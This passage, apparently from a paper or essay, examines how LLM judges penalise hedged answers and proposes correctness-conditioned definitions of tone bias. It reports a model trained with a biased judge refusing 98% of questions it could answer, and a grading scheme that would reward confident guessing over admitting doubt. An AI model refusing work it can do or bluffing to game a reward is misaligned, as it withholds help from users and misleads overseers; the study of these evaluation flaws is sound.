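Any effect of tone is bias in this task, because the judge has the reference answer and only has to mark correctness. Human judges were almost as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%). The AI judges generally preferred plain answers to emphatically confident ones too, so they were penalising doubt more than rewarding confidence.

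In the same paper, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. Some of this drop may be deserved, since needless doubt makes a correct answer less useful.

Newer studies have mixed results. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked seven LLMs to rate job interview answers on a five-point rubric. Hedging lowered the average rating by about 20%, from 3.28 for confident answers to 2.61 for hedged answers with the same content. The researchers chose hedges that reflect a way of speaking rather than a lack of knowledge, so the hedges should have almost no effect on an answer's quality unless the job calls for a direct style.

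Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested more recent judges on 500 pairs, each with an assertive wrong answer and a hedged correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. A strong preference for confidence would have produced much lower accuracy, but the questions had clear factual answers, and the study didn't report accuracy on the same pairs without the changes in tone. Warning the judges about confidence bias cut the errors of the two weaker judges by about half.

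The warning may have caused that improvement by making the judges ignore tone, or by making them favor hedged answers, which were always correct in this test. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that a judge that rewards a cue makes more errors only when the cue is on the worse answer, while a judge that penalizes it makes more errors only when the cue is on the better one. Testing only one placement can therefore miss a bias. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed options instead of text, fell from 99% to 42%.

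EMBER's second task, in which the judge chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one, shows the same pattern for hedging. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 96.2% when only the wrong one had a hedge, and 88.3% when only the correct one did. An evaluator who hedged only the wrong answers would have concluded that hedges made the judge more accurate.

Judges may depend less on tone when they have to check the content first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that length and confidence cues reliably shifted LLM judges' verdicts, even on identical summaries. Irrelevant cues in general had markedly less influence when the judge had to record evidence from the source, then score the summaries using those notes alone.

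Instructions can also specify how a judge should treat doubt. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grading prompt that requires the judge to accept a correct leading answer "even if hedged with uncertainty qualifiers", and to use a separate grade for answers that refuse to choose. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but as a training reward it would give a model no reason to admit doubt, because a confident guess would get the same grade as a hedged one.

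A judge that errs only on correct answers can do considerable damage in training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer questions or abstain, using rewards from LLM judges. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked "I don't know". Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem, much as Judge 5's average doesn't reveal its faults.

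### Definitions that depend on correctness

Correctness is a moderator here, not a mediator. It alters the size or direction of tone's effect, but changing an answer's tone doesn't change whether the answer is right. Most definitions of bias don't account well for moderators.

Counterfactual invariance requires that tone have no effect, so Judge 7 passes and a perfect judge fails. If only the average effect must be zero, Judge 5 passes too.

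Comparing direct and hedged answers of equal quality can detect Judge 5's fault, but only if each level of quality is compared separately. If tone and correctness are unrelated, Judge 5 scores direct answers 1.9 points lower than hedged ones at a quality of 2, because nearly all direct answers of that quality are correct. At a quality of 0, it scores them 1.9 points higher, so the two gaps would cancel in an average.

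Path-specific definitions need a similar change. Confidence affects quality through the reader's reliance on the answer, which seems a legitimate path. If an evaluator permits that path without restricting the effect along it, all three judges pass. Making correctness a resolving variable doesn't help, because no path from tone to the score runs through correctness. Plečko and Bareinboim require that, along a permitted path, the effect on the score match the effect on the outcome. This rule works only if it applies separately to correct and wrong answers.

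The excess effect needs the same condition. For each value k of correctness,

excess effect at k = effect of confidence on score when K = k − effect of confidence on quality when K = k

An unbiased judge must have an excess of zero in both cases:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 5 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Judge 6 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Judge 7 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

An evaluator who needs a single figure can average the absolute errors, which gives 2 for Judge 5 and 1 for each of the others. Measuring these effects requires direct and hedged versions of both correct and wrong answers, as in the experiment by Fein and colleagues.

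The conditional definition doesn't distinguish a judge that misuses tone from one that can't reliably tell which answers are correct. Suppose half of the answers are correct and a judge can check them with 80% accuracy. By the formula 2p − 1, the judge should add 0.6 points for directness when an answer passes the check and deduct 0.6 when it fails. Some correct answers fail the check, so the average reward for directness in correct answers is 0.36 points instead of 1, an excess of −0.64. In wrong answers, the excess is +0.64. With a 95% accurate check, the excesses shrink to −0.19 and +0.19.

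This judge makes the best possible use of the information it has, so reducing its remaining errors requires a better check rather than a different treatment of tone. To test whether a judge misuses tone, an evaluator can group answers by the result of the judge's check instead of by true correctness. The evaluator should then calculate the expected effect of tone in each group from the share of answers in that group that are actually correct. An evaluator who used the judge's own estimate of that share would overlook the error of an overconfident judge.
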